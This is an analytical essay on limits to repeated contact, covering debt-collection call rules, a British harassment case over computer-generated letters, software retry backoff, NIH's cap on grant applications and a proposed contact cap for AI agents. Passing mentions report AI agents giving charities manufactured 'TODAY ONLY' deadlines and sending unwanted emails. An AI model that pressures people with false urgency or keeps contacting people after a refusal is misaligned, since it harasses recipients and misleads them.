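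A collector who stays within both limits is instead presumed to have complied. Both presumptions are rebuttable, so they hold only until someone proves otherwise.

Suppose a collector calls and leaves a message on Wednesday 1 April, then calls six times on Friday 3 April. Seven calls in a week are within the limit, but a court may treat the six on Friday as evidence of an intent to harass. Two unanswered calls within five minutes or a string of voicemails can also count against a collector, as can anything the person said earlier, such as that they don't owe the money, won't pay it or don't want to hear about it again. A court can also consider whether the collector has sworn at the person, threatened them or called at inconvenient times.

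A collector that exceeds the limit can also defend the extra calls. If the line drops near the end of a long discussion about a settlement, the collector has a good argument for calling back immediately. If someone's payment has failed and the original lender will add a late fee the next day, the collector can argue that it had to warn them. Offering a "one-time only" discount that expires tomorrow is no defence if the collector could have offered the same terms later in the month. The urgency has to be real and outside the collector's control, unlike the "TODAY ONLY" deadlines that the AI Village agents gave to charities.

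The CFPB also had to define what counts as a call.

| Contact | Does it count towards the seven? |
|---|---|
| The phone rings and nobody answers | Yes |
| The call reaches voicemail | Yes, even if the collector can't leave a message |
| The line is busy or out of service | No |
| The person agreed to the call within the past seven days | No, unless they have since withdrawn consent or discussed the debt by phone |
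| The number turns out to belong to somebody else | No, once the collector finds out |
| E-mail or text message | No |

The number of calls allowed matters only until the person asks the collector to stop calling. After that, the collector may not phone at all, apart from a few exceptions such as calls that another law requires. The collector may still write, unless the person refuses letters and emails as well.

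Regulation F doesn't limit the total number of calls. A collector could call once a day for a year without getting an answer and never exceed seven calls in any seven days, though a court could still find the pattern harassing. The Chinese lender's software, which called small debtors almost twice a day, would have exceeded the limit nearly every week.

### Three debts, 21 calls

The limit of seven calls a week applies to each debt separately. The CFPB gives the example of someone with one medical debt and two credit card debts, all with the same collector. The collector may count each unanswered call toward any one of the three debts, so it can make 21 calls in a week and still be presumed to have complied. Student loans that one company serviced under a single account number are an exception and count as one debt.

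The pause after a conversation also applies to each debt separately. If a collector speaks to someone on Monday only about a medical bill, it doesn't have to wait before calling about a credit card. Each collector's calls are also counted separately, so a person whose three debts are with three firms could receive 21 calls as well.

Other channels create a similar gap, which Regulation F covers with a general standard instead of a numerical limit. A collector who makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several e-mails hasn't exceeded the limit on calls, but the CFPB considers the combined effect likely to be harassment, which the law forbids through any medium. It takes the same view of a collector who never calls but sends many texts a day for several days to someone who doesn't reply.

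Experian's *Insights into CFPB's Latest Debt Collection Proposal* describes an earlier outline of the rule that would have limited collectors to six calls, e-mails or letters a week in total. A combined limit is harder to evade by switching from calls to e-mail, but it counts a letter, which the recipient can open when they like, the same as a phone call. The final rule limits the number of calls but leaves courts to decide how many e-mails are too many, so a debtor who receives seven calls and five e-mails can't easily tell whether the collector has broken the law.

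The call limits are still in force, and none of the planned rules in the CFPB's July 2026 agenda would change them. *CFPB releases 2026 regulatory agenda detailing planned rulemakings* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) summarises the agenda. The agency's only plan for debt collection is to reconsider which firms count as "larger participants" in the market. The limits may not be permanent, though, because the agenda is a delayed version of one for autumn 2025 and mostly reconsiders rules from the previous administration.

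### Who answers for a computer's letters

A numerical limit is easy to check, but a rule also has to specify who is responsible when a machine exceeds it. British Gas argued for one answer before the Court of Appeal in London in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* (2009).

Lisa Ferguson, who ran a property investment business, switched her gas supply from British Gas to nPower in May 2006. From that August, British Gas sent her bills for gas she hadn't bought and threatened to cut off her supply, sue her and report her to credit agencies. This went on for about six months according to Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009), or eight according to Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment*. She telephoned and wrote repeatedly, complained to the energy watchdog and sent a letter to the company's chairman, who didn't reply. Some employees apologised and promised that the letters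 would stop, but more arrived.

Ferguson sued for £10,000 under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, which forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. British Gas asked the court to strike out the claim, that is, to end it without a trial because it had no prospect of success. Among other things, the company argued that a computer had generated the letters, so she shouldn't have taken them as seriously as letters from a person.

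Lord Justice Jacob answered that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". He also thought that automation could make the threats more alarming. None of her complaints had had any effect, so Ferguson couldn't know whether the threat to damage her credit rating would be carried out. He suggested that the system must sometimes have seemed to her like "a monster machine out of control". The European survey about debt-collection scripts found that people expected to feel less stigma with an AI assistant, but they were reading scripts, not trying to stop unwanted contact.

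Jacob also said that British Gas's system had at the very least allowed the conduct to happen. That reasoning would apply whoever, or whatever, had chosen the words. It would therefore cover an agent even if his remark about programming didn't, which a company might argue because nobody types in the particular sentences that a language model writes.

British Gas also argued that Ferguson had to identify a particular person in the company who was responsible. The judges provisionally disagreed. They thought the law should treat a company as knowing what its employees know, even if its senior managers know nothing about the case. They thought Ferguson could also succeed without proving actual knowledge, by showing that a reasonable person with the relevant information would have recognised the letters as harassment. 5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, a summary by a barristers' chambers,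 adds that the Act contains no defence of accidental harassment. If other courts follow the judges' view, a company can't excuse itself by saying that the staff who received the complaints had no control over the computer.

The Court of Appeal decided only that Ferguson had an arguable case that British Gas had harassed her. It gave only a preliminary view on what a company knows, because the two sides hadn't argued that point fully. British Gas then settled for an undisclosed sum, so no trial tested the facts.

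The case also shows that a vague standard can be expensive to enforce. The court ordered British Gas to pay Ferguson's costs of £10,575, which were already more than she was claiming. She had been paying for the case herself, and if she had lost, she would probably have had to cover the company's much larger costs. The Act also covers only grave harassment, so two or three unwanted reminders are unlikely to qualify. A limit on the number of calls leaves less to argue about, at least when the calls are reliably logged.

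### How programmers limit retries

Programmers face a simpler version of the follow-up problem whenever one program sends another a request and gets no answer. Retrying often works because many failures are brief. But a retry takes almost no effort, so engineers have had to build in limits on when to stop.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping large online services running, explains what can go wrong without a limit on retries. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the programs that sent them try again a second later. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then rejects 300 the following second. If this continued for a minute, 6,000 requests a second would be failing, although the original overload was only 1%. In practice, the server may crash first and pass its load to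 other servers, which then crash too. Even if new requests drop to 9,000 a second, the outage may continue because the server is too busy rejecting retries to recover. An office with a backlog could fall further behind in a similar way if every week of delay brought another round of reminders.

The usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which a program multiplies the wait after each failure, typically by two. If the first wait is one second, the next three are two, four and eight seconds. A program that retried every second would make 3,600 retries in an hour, while one that doubled its wait would make 11 in the first hour and 16 in the first day.

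Backoff can still fail if many programs follow the same schedule. If 1,000 programs lose contact with a server at the same moment, and each waits one second before retrying, then two, then four, the server receives 1,000 requests at once each time. Engineers therefore add *jitter*, a random change to each wait, to spread out the retries. *Exponential backoff*, a guide from the web-hosting company Vercel, attributes a slow recovery at Google Cloud in June 2025 to a lack of random delays. Programs that restarted together overwhelmed a database they all used, and one region took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover, compared with about 40 minutes elsewhere.

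Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Google's example has three layers above a database: the code in a user's browser, a frontend server and a backend server. Each layer makes up to four attempts, counting the first try and three retries. If the database is down, the browser code tries the frontend four times, the frontend tries the backend four times for each of those requests, and the backend tries the database four times for each of the resulting 16. One click therefore produces 64 database requests, even though each layer makes only four attempts per request it receives. With n layers that each make a attempts, the database receives aⁿ requests. *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, from the IEEE Computer Society, gives a similar example in which three calls at each of three levels make 27.

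Google advises engineers to decide which layer of a system should retry a failed request instead of letting every layer do so. It also recommends a shared time limit that each layer passes on to the next. If the first layer has 30 seconds to answer and uses seven, the next gets 23. If that one uses four, the one after it gets 19. No layer can restart the 30 seconds, and all of them can stop once the original request has expired.

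A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries, which a limit on each request doesn't do when there are thousands of requests. Google suggests, for instance, that a program should make no more than 60 retries a minute across all its requests and should not retry any further failures. Goh (2018), in slides for a conference of reliability engineers, gives a proportional version in which retries may make up only 10% of outgoing requests. A program that sends 900 new requests can then add at most 100 retries, even if every request fails.

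A *circuit breaker*, named after the safety switch in a house, temporarily stops a program from calling a failing service. According to the programming guide awesome-everything, it monitors the rate of failures. Once the rate passes a threshold, the program treats every further call as failed without trying it. After a pause, the breaker usually lets a trial request through to check whether the service has recovered.

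Google requires these precautions of the programs that make requests because a server has to do work even to refuse them. According to Google's *Handling Overload*, rejecting some simple requests takes a server almost as much work as answering them. Someone who receives messages from a thousand agents has a similar problem, since they have to refuse each one. Google's remedy is for the sending program to track how often the server rejects its requests and hold some back. It is better to build this in before the software is released. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* warns that a faulty retry rule on millions of phones can take weeks to correct, since users have to install the update.

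### Why a person isn't a server

E-mail servers follow a published standard, *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), which requires a server to wait before retrying a failed delivery, generally for at least 30 minutes. The server should usually keep trying for at least four to five days before it gives up. An older standard, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, gives the same figures and also advises servers to keep a list of the machines they can't reach.

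A mail server that retries every 30 minutes can make 240 attempts in five days. These attempts reach only another machine, and the human recipient sees at most one e-mail. The same number of attempts would be unacceptable if each one interrupted a person. The standard also encourages persistence, because a server that gave up after an hour would lose mail whenever the receiving server was down overnight.

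Engineers limit retries to protect server capacity, so their limits offer little guidance on how many messages a person should have to tolerate. A fifth request does almost no harm to a server with capacity to spare, but a person may resent a fifth message even when they have time to answer it.

Waiting longer before retrying a broken server makes the next attempt more likely to work, because somebody is usually repairing it, but a person's continued silence more often suggests that they aren't interested. An institution that owes someone a decision on a claim is more like the server in this respect, since its delay reveals little about whether the claim is good.

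Servers also give clearer refusals. Google recommends separate response codes for temporary and permanent failures, and a specific code for overload. On the web, the code 401 means that the request lacks valid credentials, which waiting won't fix. E-mail servers use codes beginning with 4 for temporary failures and codes beginning with 5 for permanent ones. A job applicant would learn a lot from a reply that made the same distinction, but most employers who aren't interested send nothing.

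When a reply doesn't arrive in time, the sending program can't determine whether the other program missed the request or carried it out but the answer was lost. Engineers often handle this by labelling each request so that the recipient can detect a duplicate and ignore it. A person, however, has to read at least part of a second message to find out that it repeats the first.

### Six grant applications a year

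The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, introduced a more recent limit that applies to people but was written with AI in mind. Volunteers from the research community review NIH's applications. In a Federal Register notice, NIH (2025) said it would accept at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, starting with applications due on or after 25 September 2025. NIH also stopped considering applications substantially written by AI.

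The notice cites the strain on reviewers as the reason, and refers to evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Michael Lauer, a former senior NIH official, described one such investigator in a Science report that SoylentNews reposted. He said most of the applications seemed partly or entirely AI-generated.

In 2024 only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025). The others presumably stopped earlier because an application took weeks of work, or because they had no more ideas worth funding.

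If NIH rejects an application and the investigator revises and resubmits it, the new version also counts toward the limit of six. Someone who submits three projects and resubmits each one once has therefore reached the limit. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), a university centre's summary of NIH's guidance, explains that an application counts once it has passed an administrative check, even if the investigator withdraws it after peer review. Training and conference grants are exempt.

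An application with several principal investigators counts toward each one's limit. But University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) points out that NIH does not limit how many applications a researcher can join in another role, such as co-investigator. A laboratory with five people eligible to lead projects could therefore submit 30 applications a year, all written by the same person. Regulation F has a similar gap, because the number of calls a collector can make depends on the number of debts. UIC's *NIH Updates* (2026) describes a law that tries to prevent a similar evasion by companies. It requires a yearly limit on each firm's applications for small-business research grants, and counts the firm and its affiliates together.

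The limit also affects people who don't use AI. Jason Rasgon, an entomologist at Pennsylvania State University, said he had submitted four proposals in one round and five in the next, and planned three to five more, about twice the limit in total. He said he had written them without AI and needed that many to keep his laboratory open. Lauer supported the limit but acknowledged that choosing the number was hard, since NIH didn't want to stop honest scientists from doing their work.

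The limit was still in force in 2026, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, but total applications kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the review round that ended in May 2026. NIH had already received more than 35,000 for the round ending in January 2027, before the small-business deadlines. To cope, reviewers will discuss only 30–35% of applications in most meetings, instead of about half, and applicants will get shorter summaries of the discussion.

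NIH gives no cause for the increase. AI may have helped more people apply, but researchers who have lost grants also have reason to apply more often. The total might have been even higher without the limit. But a limit on each sender can't keep the total down if there are more senders, or if most of them were already well below the limit.

### When a limit becomes a target

Some critics fear that a numerical limit encourages people to go right up to it. When the CFPB proposed its rule in 2019, Representative Maxine Waters, chair of the House Financial Services Committee, said it would allow collectors to harass consumers. CU Times' *CFPB debt collection plan would harass consumers* (2019) reports that she cited about 81,500 complaints about debt collection from the previous year. Those complaints are evidence that collectors were already causing trouble under a law with no numerical limit,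 but they can't show how collectors would behave under one.

The stopping rule suggests that the fear would be justified only if a collector would have made more than three calls but held back to avoid being sued. If a collector would stop after three calls because a fourth wouldn't pay, permission to make seven changes nothing. If it would have made 13, the limit cuts that to seven. Regulation F makes collectors less afraid of being sued over the first seven calls, because anyone who complains about them has to overcome a presumption of compliance.

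Both effects can occur at once. Suppose that, before the rule, 80 debtors received three calls a week each and the other 20 received 20 each, for a total of 640. If collectors then called everybody seven times a week, the total would rise to 700. The 20 people who had been called most would get about a third as many calls as before, and the other 80 would get more than twice as many. Whether the rule did good would depend on how much worse 20 calls are than seven.

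Counts of collectors' calls before and after November 2021 would show how large each effect was, but they are hard to find. The NIH figures don't show this either. If 13 of 1,000 applicants send ten applications each and the rest send fewer than six, a limit of six removes 52 applications. If one in ten of the rest then sends one more, that adds about 99. The total could therefore rise because people treat six as the expected number, but it would also rise if money were short and nobody had heard of the limit. A jump in the number of investigators who submit exactly six would be better evidence, but NIH's notice about the record volumes doesn't include that figure.

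Senders are more likely to use their whole allowance when each attempt costs little. A call centre has to pay someone to make the seventh call, so it will often stop before then, but an automated system can make exactly seven calls to every debtor every week. Courts can still respond under Regulation F, because staying within seven calls creates only a presumption of compliance, which a relentless pattern can rebut. But this protects only debtors who complain, and most people who get seven calls a week will probably just stop answering the phone.

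## What a contact cap for agents would have to specify

To make a limit of seven calls in seven days workable, the CFPB had to decide whether a busy signal counted as a call and when the seven days began. A *contact cap* for agents is an explicit limit on how many times they may try to contact a recipient about one matter within a stated period. It would need more definitions than the call limit because an agent can phone, write, text and post comments, and other agents may be doing the same for the same principal.

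Universities already limit a similar kind of contact. In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on people, including how researchers recruit participants. Recruiters often write to strangers, who have no obligation to reply and mostly don't. Brown University allows researchers to contact a potential participant no more than three times per study, because people who get repeated unsolicited requests may feel harassed. It also forbids researchers to treat silence as agreement. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy, *Subject recruitment through direct invitation*, sets the same limit unless the board approves more, and requires researchers to state the period over which they will make the attempts. The University of Utah IRB suggests a single reminder in *Recruitment Methods* (2026) and asks researchers to limit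 and justify any further contact.

### What counts as an attempt

It is safer for a cap to count anything that calls for the recipient's attention as an attempt, whether or not they answer. If the cap limited only "messages", an agent could obey it and still send calendar invitations and connection requests, or ring a number forty times without leaving a voicemail. A note that the agent splits into five texts counts as five attempts, because the recipient's phone buzzes five times.

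An e-mail that bounces reaches nobody, so it needn't count toward the cap. But a bounce shouldn't justify moving to a more intrusive channel. Utah's board tells researchers to try another e-mail address or a postal address before they phone. If an agent can't tell whether a message went out, it should count it. Then, if the agent is wrong, the sender loses one attempt, but the recipient doesn't get a duplicate.

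A cap of three attempts per channel allows 15 attempts across e-mail, text, phone, post and a professional network. UNMC avoids this by counting attempts across all channels together. US telephone law does the same with calls and texts for some automated messages. If a bank warns a customer about possible fraud without the customer's consent to such messages, *Delivery restrictions* in the Code of Federal Regulations allows at most three calls and texts in total per event over three days.

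A combined count still lets a sender change channels, which can help if somebody never reads e-mail. Utah's board generally forbids researchers from phoning people who aren't expecting a call, but it allows one after an unanswered letter if the letter announced the call and explained how to decline it. The recipient can then prevent the more intrusive call with one short reply.

### Whose attempts count together

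A separate cap for each agent is easy to program but does little to protect the recipient. If a company runs five agents and each may try the same person three times, that person gets 15 attempts. The cap therefore has to apply to the principal's total across all its agents, and it has to define which entities count as one principal. For example, a bank's mortgage and insurance arms may be separate companies. Under US telemarketing law, a customer's request that a company stop calling covers its affiliates only if the customer would reasonably expect it to, given the name the caller used and the product on offer. A cap could use the same test.

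A cap would also have to define the recipient. If it allowed three attempts per person, an agent could contact all 30 employees of a company and make 90 attempts about one contract. In the case of The Sun's reporter and the victim of sexual assault, Tobitt reports that the third call went to the victim's partner. A per-person cap would have counted this as a first call to the partner, but IPSO treated it as a third call to the victim.

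Even a perfect count for each principal leaves out the other principals.

| How senders count | Most attempts on one person with a cap of three |
|---|---|
| One agent, all channels together | 3 |
| One agent, five channels separately | 15 |
| Five agents of one principal, separately | 15 |
| 200 principals, each counting all its agents and channels together | 600 |

If each message takes 50 cents' worth of attention, as in the earlier example, 600 messages cost the recipient $300, even though every sender has obeyed the rule. Lowering the cap from three messages per sender to one would still allow 200 messages. To limit the total, somebody at the recipient's end has to count the messages from all senders together.

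The Medical University of South Carolina let researchers approach patients they had never treated, but allowed no more than three study teams to contact the same patient within six months (Pittman, Bell and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing study recruitment through implementation of an opt-out, cold contact process*). The university later dropped the limit because no patient had reached it and none had complained.

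The University of Rochester's medical centre lets each study team message a patient up to twice through the hospital's online portal, and several teams may recruit the same patient at once. Dykes, Gardner and colleagues (2024) report in *Implementation of MyChart for recruitment at an academic medical center* that 19 studies sent 8,240 messages to 8,168 patients, so almost no patients received more than one.

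Studies at Rochester took an average of 231 days to get from first consultation to first message. This slow approval process meant that few teams were sending at any one time, so it limited contact much as a cap shared across teams would. Two hundred AI agents, by contrast, could all start on the same afternoon. Even for human teams, speakers at a 2024 conference on recruitment recommended monthly limits for each patient and daily maximums for each study team, according to Byrne, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Digital and community-engaged approaches to improve research participant recruitment*.

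### One matter, and when the count starts again

If every new matter brings a new allowance, senders gain by dividing one matter into several. With three attempts allowed per matter, a seller with 12 products could claim 12 matters and make 36 attempts. Regulation F has this weakness because it counts by debt, and so do ethics boards that count by study. One workable test treats two attempts as the same matter if the recipient would expect one answer to settle both. Somebody who turns down a firm's accounting software would expect that refusal to cover the premium version too. Two vacancies with the same employer are separate matters, because a rejection for one doesn't decide the other.

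The period matters as much as the number. US law allows up to three recorded calls to a home within any 30 days for some non-sales purposes, or about 36 a year. Without minimum gaps, a sender could also use all three attempts in one morning, before the recipient has looked at the first. Utah's board suggests waiting about seven days after an e-mail and 14 after a letter. *A population-based approach for implementing change from opt-out to opt-in research permissions* describes a hospital project that asked patients whether researchers might contact them. Staff sent at most two reminders, a month apart. Lengthening the gap after each attempt, as programmers do with backoff, helps because people fail to reply for different reasons. A second message after a few days reaches someone who overlooked the first, while a later one reaches someone who was on holiday.

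A cap also has to define what resets the count. A reply is the obvious choice because it shows that the recipient is taking part, but it has to come from a person. If automatic replies counted, an agent writing to an office that acknowledges every e-mail would never reach the limit.

New facts are harder to define, because a sender can produce them. A seller can create a reason to write again by cutting the price, as a debt collector can by offering a "one-time only" discount. A fact should reset the count only if it arose outside the sender's control and could change the recipient's answer, as a safety recall might. IPSO applied a similar idea when it cleared the Daily Record for approaching a man three years after he had asked for no contact. According to Tobitt, the newspaper had to give him a fair chance to answer "new allegations or a significantly new slant on a story".

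Finally, a cap would have to specify what the agent does when it reaches the limit. If it just stops, its principal may believe for weeks that it is still trying. It should instead return the matter to the principal with a list of its attempts. The principal can then write personally, and the effort of doing so will again limit the number of follow-ups, unless the principal asks another agent to write them.

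### When the recipient refuses

A refusal should end contact on the matter at once, even if the agent has attempts left. The exception is a recipient who owes the principal a legal or contractual duty to respond, such as an insurer that has to decide an appeal. This exception has to be narrow, because a duty to pay doesn't include a duty to keep responding. US law lets debtors stop a collector's calls, though the collector can still go to court.

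An agent also has to recognise a refusal. US rules on automated texts list seven replies, including "stop", "cancel" and "unsubscribe", that always withdraw consent. Any other wording also counts if a reasonable person would understand it as a request to stop. Older software could only look for the listed words, whereas a language model can apply the wider test, though it will sometimes get it wrong, as the matchmaking agent did when it missed soft refusals. The law gives senders up to ten business days to act on a request, but an agent that reads its replies has no need to send more messages during that time.

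Soft refusals are the hardest replies to write a rule for. Someone who writes "try me after the summer" has invited one message in September. Someone who writes "not right now" has not invited any, so the agent should stop and leave them a way to get back in touch. The hospital project instead sent patients who chose "not ready" a message with a link to a page about what agreeing would mean. A patient can easily ignore one link, but a sales agent with the same policy would give every hesitant customer another pitch.

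When an agent can't tell whether a reply is a refusal, it should stop. Pressing on after misreading a refusal is the more serious mistake because the recipient has to refuse again, whereas someone who was interested can write back if the agent drops them. The agent also shouldn't treat a refusal as undecided by asking the person to reconsider. By the victim's account, The Sun's reporter heard two refusals in the first call and then offered to ring again the next day.

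An out-of-office reply is neither an answer nor a refusal. The original message still counts as an attempt, because the recipient will find it on returning, but the agent should count the wait before its next attempt from the return date. If the reply says the person has left and names a successor, the agent may use any remaining attempts to write to the successor.

People and organizations can refuse contact in advance by publishing a policy, so an agent has to look for one before its first attempt. If the policy covers the message, the cap is zero. A notice that forbids sales calls doesn't cover a reporter, and an insurer can't avoid its duty to decide appeals by announcing that it doesn't accept them. The US national do-not-call registry lists numbers whose holders have refused sales calls. A telemarketer who calls a registered number by mistake can avoid liability only by meeting several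 conditions, including having used a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old. An agent could check such a list before every attempt.

A refusal to one agent also has to bind the principal's other agents. When the programmer Dan Abramov complained about the AI Village's Christmas e-mails, he asked the agent to pass his message on to "the entire village", according to AI Digest. Under US telemarketing law, a company is liable if a contractor records a do-not-call request and nobody honours it. British newspapers have also failed to make sure that all their staff honour a refusal. Press Gazette reports that the Sunday Times sent a reporter to the home of a murderer's sister in May 2013, after the regulator had twice circulated notices that the family wanted no contact. The paper blamed a newsdesk error and set up a central database of such notices.

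The recipient may also have meant to refuse contact about more than one matter. US rules let a company send one text to confirm a request to stop and ask which kinds of message the person meant. If the person doesn't answer, the company must stop sending every kind that needs consent. This is a sensible default for agents because the recipient doesn't have to write twice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has delayed a broader "revoke all" rule until 2027, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FCC Delays Revoke All Consent Rule For Robocalls And Text Messages* (2026).

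### An illustrative rule

The rule below is only an illustration, and no law or standard contains it.

> **Illustrative rule.** An agent may make at most three unanswered attempts to reach one person about one matter. Attempts through any channel, by any agent of the same principal, count towards the three. The agent waits at least 3 days after the first attempt, 7 after the second and 14 after the third. If the person still has not replied, it stops and returns the matter to its principal. A refusal ends contact on the matter at once, unless the person owes the principal a legal or contractual duty to respond. Only a reply from the person or a material new fact resets the count.

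An agent that sends its first message on day 0 may try again on days 3 and 10, and returns the matter to its principal on day 24. The principal must not be able to restart the agent by pressing a button, because a principal who did so each time the matter came back would send 47 messages in a year.

In the earlier invented example, a cap of three messages would give the sender and recipient a joint gain of $7.82, compared with $8.40 for five messages and $5.97 for the 13 sent without a cap. The cap would therefore prevent two worthwhile messages but still be much better than no cap. The best number would change if the chance of success declined at a different rate.

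### A sales prospect

An agent offers accounting software to the manager of a dental practice. She ignores an e-mail, a second e-mail three days later, and a call a week after that. The agent then stops contacting her. If she had replied that the practice was happy with its current software, the agent would have stopped immediately. The rule works well here, and the seller loses little.

The rule works less well for dental practices in general. It doesn't limit how many strangers the agent contacts, so the agent may write to 10,000 practices and send up to 30,000 messages. Hospitals have dealt with this problem by releasing patients' names in batches. In South Carolina, a study that needs 200 participants gets 300 names, and the team can request more once it has reviewed or contacted those. Rochester gives study teams 2,000 names at a time. Both hospitals did this mainly to limit access to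 patients' data, but a cap for agents could use the same method.

### A tenant with a broken boiler

A tenant's boiler fails on 5 January. The lease requires the landlord to repair it, so the tenant asks an agent to arrange the repair. The agent writes to the landlord that day and again on 8 and 15 January. The landlord doesn't reply, and on 29 January the agent tells the tenant that it couldn't arrange the repair. The tenant has now been without heating for 24 days, although the agent has followed the rule throughout.

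The exception for duties makes this worse, because it gives the landlord a reason to ignore the tenant rather than answer. The exception applies when the recipient refuses, so the agent may carry on if the landlord writes "stop e-mailing me about the boiler", but has to stop after three attempts if the landlord writes nothing.

To correct this, the exception would have to cover silence as well as refusal, and the gaps between messages would have to depend on how urgent the problem is. The agent should also tell the tenant within a day or two that nobody has answered, so that the tenant can phone the landlord or complain to an authority, either of which would probably be more useful than a fourth e-mail.

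A wider exception would also let a company's agents write to customers without limit if the company's standard terms required customers to answer its messages. One solution would be to exempt only duties owed in the course of a business or public office, which would cover the landlord and the insurer but not the customer or the debtor.

### A reporter seeking comment

A newspaper's agent asks a company director to comment on an accusation in an article that will appear the next day. The director doesn't reply. Under a rule requiring three days between attempts, the agent can't try again until after the article is out. A human reporter would have phoned within the hour and then tried the press office. The delay harms the director most, because he loses the chance to answer the accusation before people read it.

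The newspaper chose the publication date, so an exception for any deadline would let senders qualify by setting their own. A better exception would allow shorter gaps only if waiting would harm the recipient. It would cover the director, but not a sender whose own project is running out of time.

Suppose the director had replied that he wouldn't comment and wanted no further contact, and two weeks later the newspaper received a document accusing him of fraud. The rule resets the count of unanswered attempts when there is a new fact, but it never lifts a refusal, so the agent couldn't ask him about the document.

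British press rules would probably allow the question. IPSO's *Help with press harassment* (2025), a leaflet for the public, says that a journalist must stop when asked unless a specific and adequate public interest justifies continuing. Press Gazette reports that, in a case against the Sunday Life, IPSO said no-contact notices "do not act as blanket bans". IPSO accepted a polite e-mail about new claims, partly because the person needed an opportunity to respond.

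The rule could allow one more attempt after a refusal if there is a material new fact, preferably with a human editor's approval. Giving sellers the same exception would be unwise, because they can always find something new to say about a product. The three cases could perhaps share a limit on the number of attempts, but they need different gaps between attempts and different exceptions.

### Records and do-not-contact lists

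To enforce any of this, a principal needs a record that all of its agents use and that carries the count of attempts from one session to the next, since a single e-mail can take an agent several sessions. The record should list the recipient, matter, channel, date and result of every attempt, including refusals.

If two agents check the record at the same moment, both may see two earlier attempts and send a third. The sending program can prevent this by reserving the attempt in the record before sending. If it then crashes, the record may include a message that was never sent, which is safer than omitting one that was.

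The contact record is complete only if replies reach it. In South Carolina, study teams have to log the date of each contact. When a patient refuses all research contact, the refusal goes into the medical record and the patient is removed from every active recruitment list. But Pittman and colleagues note that some teams use automated messages and may never learn that a patient wants to opt out. An agent that sends messages from an address nobody reads has the same problem, so it should use only channels where it can also receive replies.

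A shared list also lets people refuse contact without waiting for each sender to reach them. By the time of the South Carolina paper, 4,804 patients had opted out of research contact, only 147 of them by telling a research team. Most had used the patient portal, some before anyone had called them.

A hospital can keep such a list because it already holds the patients' records. A do-not-contact list for all principals would be riskier. It would contain the addresses of people who read their messages closely enough to refuse them, which would be useful to a spammer. If it also recorded what each person refused, it could reveal that someone had turned down a debt adviser or a cancer trial. Under US telemarketing law, a telemarketer already needs a person's express permission to share their do-not-call request with anyone except the company it is calling for and that company's affiliates.

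One safeguard is to publish a *hash* of each address instead of the address itself. A hash is a scrambled code that a sender can calculate from an address it already has but can't directly turn back into the address. Hashing protects phone numbers poorly, because there are at most ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer can hash them all. Alternatively, a central service could hold the list and tell a sender only whether a given address is on it. The service would have to limit the number of queries, and its operator would learn who was planning to contact whom.

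Even the existing lists may not last. In October 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) warned that the FCC had described company-specific do-not-call rules as "older rules that may no longer be necessary". According to the federation, these are the only rules that make telemarketers stop when a customer tells them to. The rules, which require a company to honour a request for five years, were still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 20 July 2026.

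### Linking agents to principals

Counting contacts per principal works only if somebody can tell which agents belong to each principal, and the recipient usually can't. In September 2026, Schneier published two e-mails he had received from agents (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). One agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and wasn't allowed to borrow its operator's identity. If ten such agents wrote to him, he couldn't tell whether they had ten operators or one.

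In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. They also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent. If an agent creates ten sub-agents to divide up its work, their IDs would show that they all came from it. A contact cap could then give the ten a single shared allowance.

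Existing identifiers don't link agents to their principals well. A login token shows one website which account an agent is using, but it can't connect that activity with the agent's activity elsewhere. Several people may share an internet address, and the address may change. Without a better link, one principal could open 200 accounts and pass as 200 senders, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*.

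Newer proposals have the same aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for "traceable identity", so that people can establish which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. It also calls for agents to carry credentials that expire and can't be transferred.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation can identify the agent at fault but still not know who is accountable for it. Several people may have shared the account that the agent used, or the agent may serve many people while the organisation keeps no record of whose task it was doing. Either problem would make a contact count unreliable. The remedy is to give each agent a lasting ID linked to a named owner, and the technology for this is mature, according to the paper.

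That is plausible inside one company, which can control its own accounts, but harder when an agent crosses from one organisation to another. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole life of a delegation, and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that existing naming systems can show that an agent is valid and where to find it, but not which human is liable for it.

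A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would help somewhat. Senator Mark Warner formally introduced it on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A summary of the June draft from Warner's office (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, which would have to show websites that they have valid authorisation. The bill is mainly about agents' access to large online platforms. Proof of authorisation would show that an agent acts for somebody, but a recipient who wants to count attempts also has to know whether two agents act for the same person.

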